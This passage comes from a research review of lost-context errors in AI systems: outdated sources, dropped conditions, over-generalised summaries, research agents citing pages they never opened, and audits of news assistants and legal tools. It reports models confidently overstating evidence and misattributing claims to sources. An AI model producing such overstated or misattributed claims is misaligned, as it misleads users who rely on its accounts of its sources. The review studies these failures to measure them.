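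When the search found only the outdated passage, the models often gave a confident wrong answer, but they tended to admit uncertainty when it found neither version. A search is less likely to find only the outdated passage with Wikipedia revisions than with other kinds of correction, because the new sentence resembles the old one. *HoH* therefore provides little evidence about corrections such as a short notice that reads "Section 1 is obsolete".

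*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives a more difficult example from software security. An engineer asks whether a flaw in lodash, a widely used code library, is still unpatched. The report that first disclosed the flaw closely matches the question. The note announcing the repair mentions a release and a version number, and it ranks 420th in similarity among 2,300 documents. The system doesn't retrieve the note and answers that the flaw is unpatched.

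Retracted scientific papers pose a similar problem, because a retraction weakens the support for a paper's conclusion without necessarily showing that the conclusion is false. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the replies stated that the article had not been retracted. An original abstract normally contains no sign of a later retraction, so the test measures the models' recall rather than their reading comprehension. A system that retrieves only the abstract would depend on the same unreliable recall.

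Preferring the newest text can also be a mistake. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) uses questions about French tax law as it stood on particular past dates. A system that held only the current version of each article answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, because it relied on real law that did not apply on the date in question. The researchers treat this result as a check on their design rather than a discovery, since the current text lacked the required figure for 208 of the 209 questions.

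### Obsolete software instructions

Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run software, often work from a file of standing instructions. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested whether agents would follow an outdated line in that file. They followed it in 78 of 80 runs when it gave a command for running tests, in 55 of 80 when it described a procedure, and in none of 84 when it gave an old location for a piece of code.

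Removing the line reduced these counts to 1 of 80 for the command and 20 of 80 for the procedure, where agents had guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. When the line was correct, no agent used the obsolete path. The outdated line therefore caused most of the errors, but its effect depended on what else the agent could find. Agents running the tests had no other starting point, while those looking for the code found the right file within two steps and didn't need the old location.

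The agent referred to the instruction file before its first mistake in only 2 of the 133 runs that used an obsolete path, so a person watching it would rarely have learned where the error came from.

A model can also learn obsolete instructions in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models used deprecated functions (ones a library's developers advise against using) at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. Up-to-date documentation should help, but a model may still follow its training.

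### Conditions and exceptions

The advice about error 12 in Tern's manual is correct only under a condition stated elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested 25 questions of roughly this kind, separately from their main 959. One asks when *Star Wars: The Last Jedi* became available as a digital download, and the out-of-scope context gives the date of its Blu-ray and DVD release. The average lure rates were 21.0% for out-of-scope text and 65.1% for false text, falling to 0% and 5.8% when the correct context was also present. The pattern matches the main experiment, but each model had only 10 to 15 usable questions, and Gemma's 9.1% rate for out-of-scope text reflects a single error.

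An older test used whole documents. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Conditional QA*, collected 3,427 questions about 652 pages of British government policy. In one of them, a woman named Ann has lost her husband to cancer and asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. One section of the page lists the partner of the deceased among those who qualify, which could lead a system to answer "yes". The annotated answer has two parts:

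- Yes, if she is arranging a funeral in the UK.
- Possibly not, if another close relative of her husband is in work.

Ann mentioned neither condition, so a good answer has to give both. Sun and colleagues scored this by multiplying the mark for each answer by a measure of how well the system's list of conditions matched the annotators'. An answer that needed conditions but gave none scored zero.

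On questions with conditional answers, the best system scored 45.2 out of 100 for the answers alone and 4.7 when the conditions counted too. People scored 74.7 and 48.3. The systems scored best overall when they never named a condition, because most questions didn't need one and wrong conditions lowered the score. This scoring is a poor incentive for a system that advises the public, because it can reward a confident "yes" even when that answer is wrong, as it is for Ann.

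Language models later improved on these results but still had difficulty with conditions. In *Chain of Condition* (Lin, Lai and Feng, 2024), a model listed the conditions in the document and checked each against the user's situation, and a short program then worked out which were unresolved. On questions with conditional answers, this method scored 56.0 for the answers and 18.9 with the conditions included, compared with 40.7 and 12.9 for simply asking the model.

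*KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results on the same questions. It combined ordinary retrieval with a network of facts that a language model had extracted from the policy pages. With GPT-4o, this raised the overall score from 62.3 to 67.6, but the score for conditional questions rose only from 45.3 to 48.9. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models, which may do much better.

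Some questions have different answers under different conditions. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who was king of England in 1688, which was James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. The researchers collected 200 ambiguous questions, each with 20 Wikipedia passages from which the model has to identify the conditions that separate the possible answers. Performance improved by 20% when models identified the conditions before answering, and by another 5% when the researchers supplied them. The order seems to matter because a model that answers first may settle on one reading and never mention the other.

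Models also lose conditions when they extract facts from a text. *CondRelBench* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B could identify relations between things and the condition under which each one holds. With one worked example in the prompt, the model scored 0.68 for the relations alone and 0.53 when the condition also had to be right. A database of facts extracted this way would contain some correct relations with wrong or missing conditions, and a system that answered from it would repeat them.

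*ContextAdapt* (2026) found relatively low error rates. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, models followed a general rule even though a documented professional exception applied. They invoked an exception without good reason in 1.3%. Applying an exception to facts that trigger it may be easier than noticing that the user has left out a fact the answer depends on, as in Ann's case.

Performance gets worse when exceptions have their own exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses an invented law on spacecraft crews, under which people aged 60 or over do not have to prove that they are ready to fly, unless the mission is orbital. Leading models failed on chains of this kind, though the paper limits this claim to rules nested three levels deep. *RuleWeaver* (2026), which includes a test with 200 rules, reports one failure in which a model found the relevant facts but applied an exception backwards.

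These tests vary the logic of the exceptions, but lost-context errors often depend on where the exceptions appear. No published experiment seems to have moved an exception progressively further from its rule while leaving the rest of the document unchanged. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) comes fairly close. It places the same rule either in one section of an internal document or in the user's instruction, but it does not compare positions within the document.

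There also seems to be no experiment on quoted errors, such as the bad password advice in Tern's manual. The closest evidence is that false text misled models far more often than out-of-scope text did. But quoting an error is a different test from stating it, because the text around a quotation can include a warning that it is wrong. Researchers could measure how much the warning helps by giving models the same quotation with the warning directly before it, several pages away, or missing.

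## How often annotators find lost context in summaries and citations

Annotators who check summaries and cited answers against their sources rarely use a category that exactly matches lost context, so their counts need some interpretation.

### Summaries copied word for word

Extractive summarisation software selects a few sentences from an article and copies them in their original order. Such a summary cannot contain an invented or misquoted sentence, so any error must come from what the software left out. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, ran 16 extractive systems on 100 English news articles and had people check the 1,600 summaries for five problems.

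| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "they" refers to something different in the summary than in the article. | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | The summary doesn't make clear what such a word refers to. | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or a sentence fragment attaches to the wrong text and suggests a connection that the article doesn't make. | 18 (1.1%) |
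| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or a fragment lacks the text it needs. | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way. | 79 (4.9%) |

Some summaries had several problems. In total, 484 of the 1,600 (30.3%) had at least one.

An article about Mount Everest illustrates the first four. It reports that most climbers who attempt the mountain fail to reach the top, then that they leave thousands of pounds of trash. It continues, "That's why" an Indian army team plans to bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the army but left out the trash. In its summary, "that" refers to the failed climbs, which implies that the army is cleaning the mountain because so few people reach the summit.

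Another system copied fragments of sentences and placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so a reader would think the climbers died while cleaning. In the article, they died trying to reach the peak. A third summary opened with "But they do leave their trash", without indicating who "they" are or what "but" contrasts with.

The fifth category covers selections that mislead even though they contain no stray pronoun or linking word. One summary of an eating contest could make readers believe that football players and professional wrestlers had won it and eaten 13 pounds of steak.

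Not all of these are lost-context errors. A reader will probably notice that a summary starting with "But they" is incomplete, like the chunk about an unnamed company's revenue. The two "incorrect" categories and the misleading selections are more dangerous because the text reads smoothly. Together they affect at most 160 summaries, or 10%.

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.9% counts only the summaries that both annotators called misleading. Two annotators labelled each summary and settled their differences about pronouns and linking words by discussion, but each could keep their own opinion about misleading information because it is more subjective. If the figure had included all 149 summaries that at least one annotator called misleading, it would have been 9.3%.

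The simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of the article, caused the fewest problems. Two systems that chose the text overlapping most with a human-written summary caused the most problems. One of them often took sentences from the middle of an article, which are more likely to depend on earlier sentences. A search engine also picks passages by content rather than position, so its results may share this weakness.

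These systems are now mainly of historical interest. A current language model rewrites the source text and can replace "they" with "the climbers", so the 15.4% for unclear references would probably be much lower today. But clearer wording would not prevent the selection about the eating contest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether automatic measures gave worse scores to the summaries in which annotators had found problems. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. ExtEval is the researchers' own measure, designed for copied summaries.

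| Measure | Method | Correlation with all five problems | Correlation with other misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Counts word pairs shared with a human-written summary | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| FactCC | Tests whether the article entails each sentence | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DAE | Tests whether the article entails each grammatical link between words | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| QuestEval | Generates questions and compares the answers | 0.17 | 0.08 |
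| BERTScore | Compares words by their embeddings | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| ExtEval | Checks pronouns, linking words and emotional tone | 0.54 | 0.04 |

FactCC and DAE check one sentence or one grammatical link at a time, so a copied sentence passes easily. ExtEval did much better overall because it detects pronouns and linking words whose context is missing, but it was no better than the others on the misleading selections. The highest correlation there was only 0.14, from the ExtEval component that compares the emotional tone of the summary with that of the article.

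### Conclusions broader than the study

A language model that paraphrases can lose a limit even when the limit is in the text in front of it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of these features:

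- It was a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category without any quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense, which extends the result beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action, such as prescribing a treatment.

All other conclusions were restricted. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (kappa corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

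One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured the tendency to generalise by subtracting the share of originals with a generalised conclusion from the share of summaries with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion, compared with 89 of Llama's summaries of them, a difference of 69 percentage points. This difference understates how consistently Llama generalised, because it broadened the conclusions of 71 of the 80 abstracts that had only restricted ones.

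The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, for the four newer models that received all three versions of the request. The second version told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
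| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise conclusions, multiplying the odds across the models by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. The researchers compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Minimising the randomness of a model's output lowered the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

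For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with expert summaries published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so this does not mean that the models' rate was nearly five times as high. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 83%. The experts were a demanding comparison because they write for other specialists and have less reason to exaggerate than, say, a university's press office.

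The rates of up to 73% may include broader conclusions that the evidence justified, since Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether it did, and they point out that science needs generalisations. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" also counts as much as adding that a drug is safe, though a change of tense would harm few patients. Many of the broader conclusions don't follow even from the abstract, so they lack passage-level support too. They result from careless paraphrase, and retrieving more of the article would not necessarily prevent them.

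The reason for the tendency is uncertain. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated generic scientific claims higher than both laypeople and scientists did, so models may use generics freely because they treat them as more credible than people do.

Abstracts can also cause a lost-context error in the strict sense. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), an OpenAI model rated how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. A system that retrieves only the abstract could therefore repeat it faithfully and still overstate the finding, because the more cautious version is in the discussion.

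### Research agents that don't open their sources

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from early 2025 or before, and no one seems to have repeated their study directly with newer ones. The closest study is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* by Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), who examined seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

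Their method first extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each one, a language model searches the full text of every document the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The method then sorts the findings by topic so that a judge, also a language model, can compare related findings. The judge scores the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. The researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

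In one example, a report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than its main rival. The search for supporting evidence found that Emu3, which uses the favoured method, beat SDXL, which uses the rival method, when people judged the pictures. The search for opposing evidence found a table in the Emu3 paper in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. Citing the paper only for the human judgments would support the claim with a passage but omit a contrary result from the same document.

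The table shows the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets of questions.

| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
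| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The evidence comes from all the cited documents, so these figures combine qualifications within one source and disagreements between sources. They also depend on the judge. Two annotators scored 73 of the conclusions with the same instructions, and one of them gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. The two annotators gave the same score as each other 58% of the time.

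The agents lose context partly because they rarely open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about a hundred words. These snippets are much shorter than a typical RAG chunk and will rarely include a qualification from the body of a paper.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write the reports again. In some conditions, the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited. In others, they received instructions to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The figures are the shares of conclusions scored 3 or more.

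| Condition | Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Instructions added | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents supplied | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Supplying the documents helped less than one might expect, since a model can have the whole text and still write a conclusion that ignores half of it. Telling a model to respect the evidence also achieves little if it has only a snippet. Doing both cut the rate by more than half. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, by contrast, asking for accuracy backfired, although the models, the wording and the measure of error all differ.

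Overstatement also appeared in a small medical test of newer systems. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), reviewers checked drafts of an update to a lymphoma guideline and found 62 errors in GPT's text and 36 in Gemini's. Both models tended to exaggerate, often describing modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini tended to present early results as standard care. The error totals are a poor measure of how common lost context is, because they also include fabrications, such as 12 nonexistent studies in GPT's text.

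### Accurate quotations that don't cover the claim

One remedy is to require a model to quote its source for every claim, so readers can check the answer immediately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They gave 14 models the same retrieved sections for each of 222 synthetic clinical questions. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to every claim.

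Software first checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model then judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim. If a claim contained something the quotations didn't support, another step searched the sections the model had read for text that did. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all their claims.

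| Model | With a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly but usually quoted too little. One of its answers said that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting date. Long sentences made quoting too little more likely, and Opus wrote many of them, but it also scored below GPT-5.4 on short sentences.

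The 37.1% figure depends on the set-up. Two repeat runs gave 43.4% and 43.2%, and the figure rose to 54.0% when the researchers asked for a passage that supported every point of a claim instead of a short passage. The judgements seem sound, because two authors labelled 70 examples without knowing the judge's decisions and agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other.

The judge also recorded how claims went beyond their quotations. Of the 645 claims for which Opus supplied a verbatim quotation, 9 inflated the scope, such as by applying advice for people with diabetes to everyone, and 40 inflated the strength, such as by changing "may" to "should". Across all 14 models, 115 of 7,049 claims (1.6%) inflated the scope and 293 (4.2%) inflated the strength.

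Models may lose the limits on a recommendation more often than the judge records, because the judge receives the question, the claim and the quotation but not the rest of the guideline. It can record inflated scope only if the quotation contains the narrower scope. If the limit is in the previous paragraph and the model left it out of both the claim and the quotation, the two match and the judge marks the claim as fully supported.

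The method can even penalise the better answer. Suppose a model has read the whole Tern manual and answers, "The Business edition of Tern encrypts every copy", quoting only section 8. The quotation doesn't mention an edition, so the judge should mark the claim as partially supported. If the model had left out the edition, the claim would have been marked as fully supported. To get that rating for the careful answer, the model would also have to quote the scope clause.

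The search that raised Opus to 85.1% doesn't solve this, because it looks for text that supports a claim, not text that limits it. It does help explain the gap, though. Most of the extra details were in the guideline, so Opus had usually read the evidence but failed to quote it. Zhang and colleagues present their figures as a measure of how easily a reader can verify an answer, and they warn that a fully supported claim may still be incomplete, outdated or unsafe.

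### Wrong citations by people

Scientists also cite papers for things the papers don't support. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, define nine types of incorrect citation. Four of them are changed numbers, altered names or details, reversed findings and garbled technical terms. The next four concern the relation between a claim and its evidence:

- Over-generalisation turns a specific finding into a broad one, for example by extending a result about Twitter to all social media.
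- An over-specific citation presents a general finding as a narrow one.
- With partial evidence, the source supports only part of the claim.
- With no evidence, it contains nothing that supports the claim.

The ninth type covers everything else. None of the nine is specifically for lost context, because the annotators compared each citation with a passage rather than the whole paper. A citation that matched its passage would count as correct even if another page of the paper qualified that passage.

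The dataset has 1,453 citations, of which 74 (5.1%) are over-generalisations and 25 (1.7%) have partial evidence. These shares don't measure how often scientists make such errors, since people made most of the incorrect examples by deliberately distorting correct citations.

Liu and colleagues also collected real examples, which are more revealing. In one, an article cited a study of 220 papers to justify holding three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". The study had counted how many focus groups researchers use and found anything from 1 to 96, with a median of 5, but it had not recommended a number. When the study's researchers examined 205 articles that referred to it, they found that 50.7% had presented its descriptive figures as advice. People evidently also make Peters and Chin-Yee's third type of generalisation, from a description to a recommendation.

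For a broader estimate than one paper can give, Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Jergas and Baethge, which combined studies of quotation errors in medical journals. A quotation error occurs when a cited source doesn't support what the citing author wrote. The review estimated an overall error rate of 25.4%, with 11.9% for major errors and 11.5% for minor ones. Rates in individual studies range from 6.7% to more than 80%, partly because strict readers find more errors than lenient ones. The estimate covers every kind of unsupported citation, so lost context can account for only part of it. It does show that human experts also sometimes cite sources that don't support their statements.

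The percentages in these studies have different denominators and different definitions of an error, so they cannot be averaged or ranked. The table lists what each percentage measures.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Text used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extractive is not Faithful* | 30.3% | Copied news summaries with at least one of five problems, many of them visible gaps | Whole article |
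| *Extractive is not Faithful* | 4.9% | Copied news summaries that both annotators found misleading in other ways | Whole article |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | 26–73 points | Increase in generalised conclusions from medical abstracts to summaries, for the three worst models | Abstract |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | 27.4–93.4% | Conclusions in research reports that a language model judged materially too strong | All documents cited in the report |
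| *Verifiable by Construction* | 37.1% | Claims by Claude Opus 5 that their quotations fully support | Quotation only |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 85.1% | The same claims, plus those for which a search found the missing support | Quotation, then the sections the model had read |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 1.6% | Claims by all 14 models that widen a scope stated in the quotation | Quotation only |
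| Liu and colleagues | 5.1% | Over-generalised citations in a dataset of mostly constructed errors | Evidence passage |
| Jergas and Baethge's review | 25.4% | Citations in medical journals with a quotation error of any kind | Cited source |

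## Audits of deployed assistants and reported incidents

Auditors test AI products already in use by asking them questions and grading the answers. For news, the most complete figures come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Researchers have also audited AI tools for lawyers.

### Four assistants and the news

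Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 main questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to all four assistants and asked them to use its own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the main questions and 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters had added.

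Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, a significant issue meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. Of the 2,709 main answers, 45% had a significant issue on at least one criterion.

| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% |
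| Accuracy | Whether the facts and direct quotations are right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information and viewpoints to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer separates opinions from facts | 6% |
| Editorialisation | Whether the answer adds opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of the answers that used the broadcaster's content |

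The sourcing figure is the highest but has the least to do with lost context. Gemini accounts for much of it. 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues, often because it gave no link to a specific page or credited a broadcaster without linking to it. The other three assistants had rates between 15% and 24%.

The rates for context and for opinion and fact are more relevant. Copilot had significant context issues in 23% of its answers, compared with 10% to 13% for the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot wrote the shortest answers. Across all four assistants, another 31% of answers had lesser context issues. The four performed about equally on opinion and fact.

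The 14% figure does not measure how often lost-context errors occur, because the journalists judged whether the answer was complete, not whether the cited source contained the missing information. For example, Copilot described the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian* without mentioning that a diver had died during the preparations. The journalist who graded the answer knew about the death, but the EBU report does not indicate whether Copilot's source mentioned it.

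The share of answers with significant context issues ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another. This may be because the assistants work better in some languages and some journalists are stricter than others. Project teams rechecked every significant issue the journalists flagged, which would remove mistaken complaints but not find errors the journalists missed.

The BBC had tested the same four assistants with its own questions in December 2024, and its data show signs of improvement by the time of the joint study. Significant context issues fell from 22% of answers to 13%, and confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Gemini's rate of context issues fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's stayed at about 24%. The BBC graded only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and its methods changed slightly. The assistants have changed considerably since mid-2025,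 when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so these rates may not describe current products.

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context and judgement. However, those audits tested how chatbots respond to manipulative questions, not how they use documents.

### Lost context among the reported errors

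The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors into 38 types and gives examples of each. Several of the examples involve lost context, which is not one of the types. The table reclassifies nine of these examples.

| Answer | What the answer missed | EBU's heading | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO has 30 members, and Sweden has not yet joined (Copilot) | The source is a news story from 2023. Sweden joined in 2024. | Accuracy | True text past its date |
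| A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford (Copilot) | The source is a BBC article from 2006. | Sourcing | True text past its date |
| There have been only seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe (ChatGPT) | The figure is for the UK alone. | Accuracy | Lost scope |
| Climate change intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024 (ChatGPT) | Only 29 of the 219 events had enough data for a detailed study. | Context | Lost qualification |
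| NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history (Copilot) | A politician said this in an interview. | Opinion and fact | Lost speaker |
| Arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility (Perplexity) | The source is a satirical column. | Sourcing | Lost genre |
| A single view of China's exports (Copilot) | The source reports a debate between two opposing views. | Context | Half-truth |
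| Francis is the current Pope (ChatGPT) | The cited source had the news that Leo XIV had succeeded him. | Accuracy | Apparent misreading |
| American tariffs on Canada and Mexico apply to fentanyl-related goods (Gemini) | The tariffs were a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. | Accuracy | Misreading |

The first seven examples resemble lost-context errors but fall under four of the EBU's headings, so no single rate in the study covers them all. Adding the rates together would count many unrelated errors. The overall figure of 45% is an upper limit, but only for errors that the journalists noticed and considered significant.

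EBU classifies the answers about NATO and the Pope as out-of-date information, although they went wrong in different ways. For NATO, Copilot accurately cited the 2023 story, which contained no correction and showed no sign of a problem except its date. The source cited for the Pope did contain the correction. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS tested Copilot, it made the same mistake about the Pope and added in the same answer that Francis had died on 21 April 2025. Having the correction evidently did not prevent the error, as *HoH* also found with old and new Wikipedia passages.

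In the climate example, researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters, had enough information to investigate 29 of them in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. ChatGPT's answer leaves out the 29, which suggests that climate change played a part in 11% of the events, whereas the researchers found its influence in 86% of the events that they could investigate. The answer also wrongly says that the researchers analysed all 219 events. Even with that error corrected, most readers would still draw the wrong conclusion from the true statement "Researchers recorded 219 events and found that climate change had intensified 25".

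Similarly, a Gemini answer about the Myanmar earthquake included the US Geological Survey's initial estimate that the death toll could exceed 10,000 but omitted the probability. According to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, the agency's model had given a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

The publisher never asserted the text of the interview or the satirical column as fact. An interview may run for several paragraphs without repeating the speaker's name, so a chunk from the middle can look like the broadcaster's own reporting. A column's title may be the only clear sign that it is satire. Both cases resemble the password advice in the Tern manual.

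Assistants can also give a definite answer when the source doesn't address the question. Perplexity found no information on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. It also claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

### What the assistants had read

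For each answer, the broadcasters saved the text, the source links and the position of any inline links, but not the passages the assistant had read. A link identifies a page, but the assistant may have read the whole page, one chunk of it or only a search snippet. For example, the research agents that Singha Roy and colleagues tracked never opened most of the pages they cited.

This makes the causes of the errors uncertain. ChatGPT may have received the full explanation of the 29 climate events and shortened it badly, in which case the model needs to write more carefully. Or it may have received a fragment that left the explanation out, in which case the search needs to return more text. The Pope example may also be a lost-context error rather than a misreading, if ChatGPT received an old sentence about Francis but not the news on the same page. The toolkit does not quote the sentence behind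 the bird flu count. If that sentence named the UK, ChatGPT misreported it. If only the headline did, the text that ChatGPT received may have lacked that limit, but ChatGPT still had no basis for adding Europe.

Auditors also have to notice an error before they can count it. The journalists in this study followed the news for a living, yet some reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which is longer than most users would spend.

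### Legal research tools in 2024

A court decision typically sets out the facts, the relevant statutes, each side's arguments and any lower court's ruling before giving the court's own conclusion. It can therefore contain many clear statements of law that the court later rejects.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial tools for American lawyers, along with GPT-4 working without a legal database. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Their definitions separate two qualities:

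- A response is correct if it is factually accurate and relevant to the question.
- A correct response is grounded if its key claims cite legal documents that validly support them. It is misgrounded if it misinterprets a source or cites one that does not apply, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is not about marriage. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

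This definition of a grounded response is stricter than the usual one in computer science because it treats an answer that is faithful to another state's case law as misgrounded. It is closer to document-level support, but goes further in one respect, because a lawyer must also know whether a later case has overturned the cited one.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
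| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

"Accurate" here means both correct and grounded. "Incomplete" covers refusals and correct responses without citations. A fourth evaluator independently checked 48 responses and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". According to Magesh and colleagues, this could be true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Some of the linked answers were clear lost-context errors. In one, Lexis+ AI stated that a new Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. In that decision, the Missouri Supreme Court described the law and then struck it down. In another answer, the tool presented a rule on searching drivers'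 vehicles as current law and cited the case that had overturned it.

Westlaw's tool often confused the participants in a case. One answer stated that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. The court had only reported that the game's owner, the defendant, had announced such a policy. The researchers describe ten Westlaw errors in detail, and in five the tool credited a court with a position that belonged to a litigant, a lower court or an overruled panel of judges. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the proportion may not apply to Westlaw's other errors.

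The hallucination rates of 17% and 33% also include invented rules and other mistakes, and the researchers did not count lost-context errors separately. They argue that a real but misleading citation may be more dangerous than an invented case. A lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for it, but to catch a misleading citation, the lawyer has to read the case and assess its authority.

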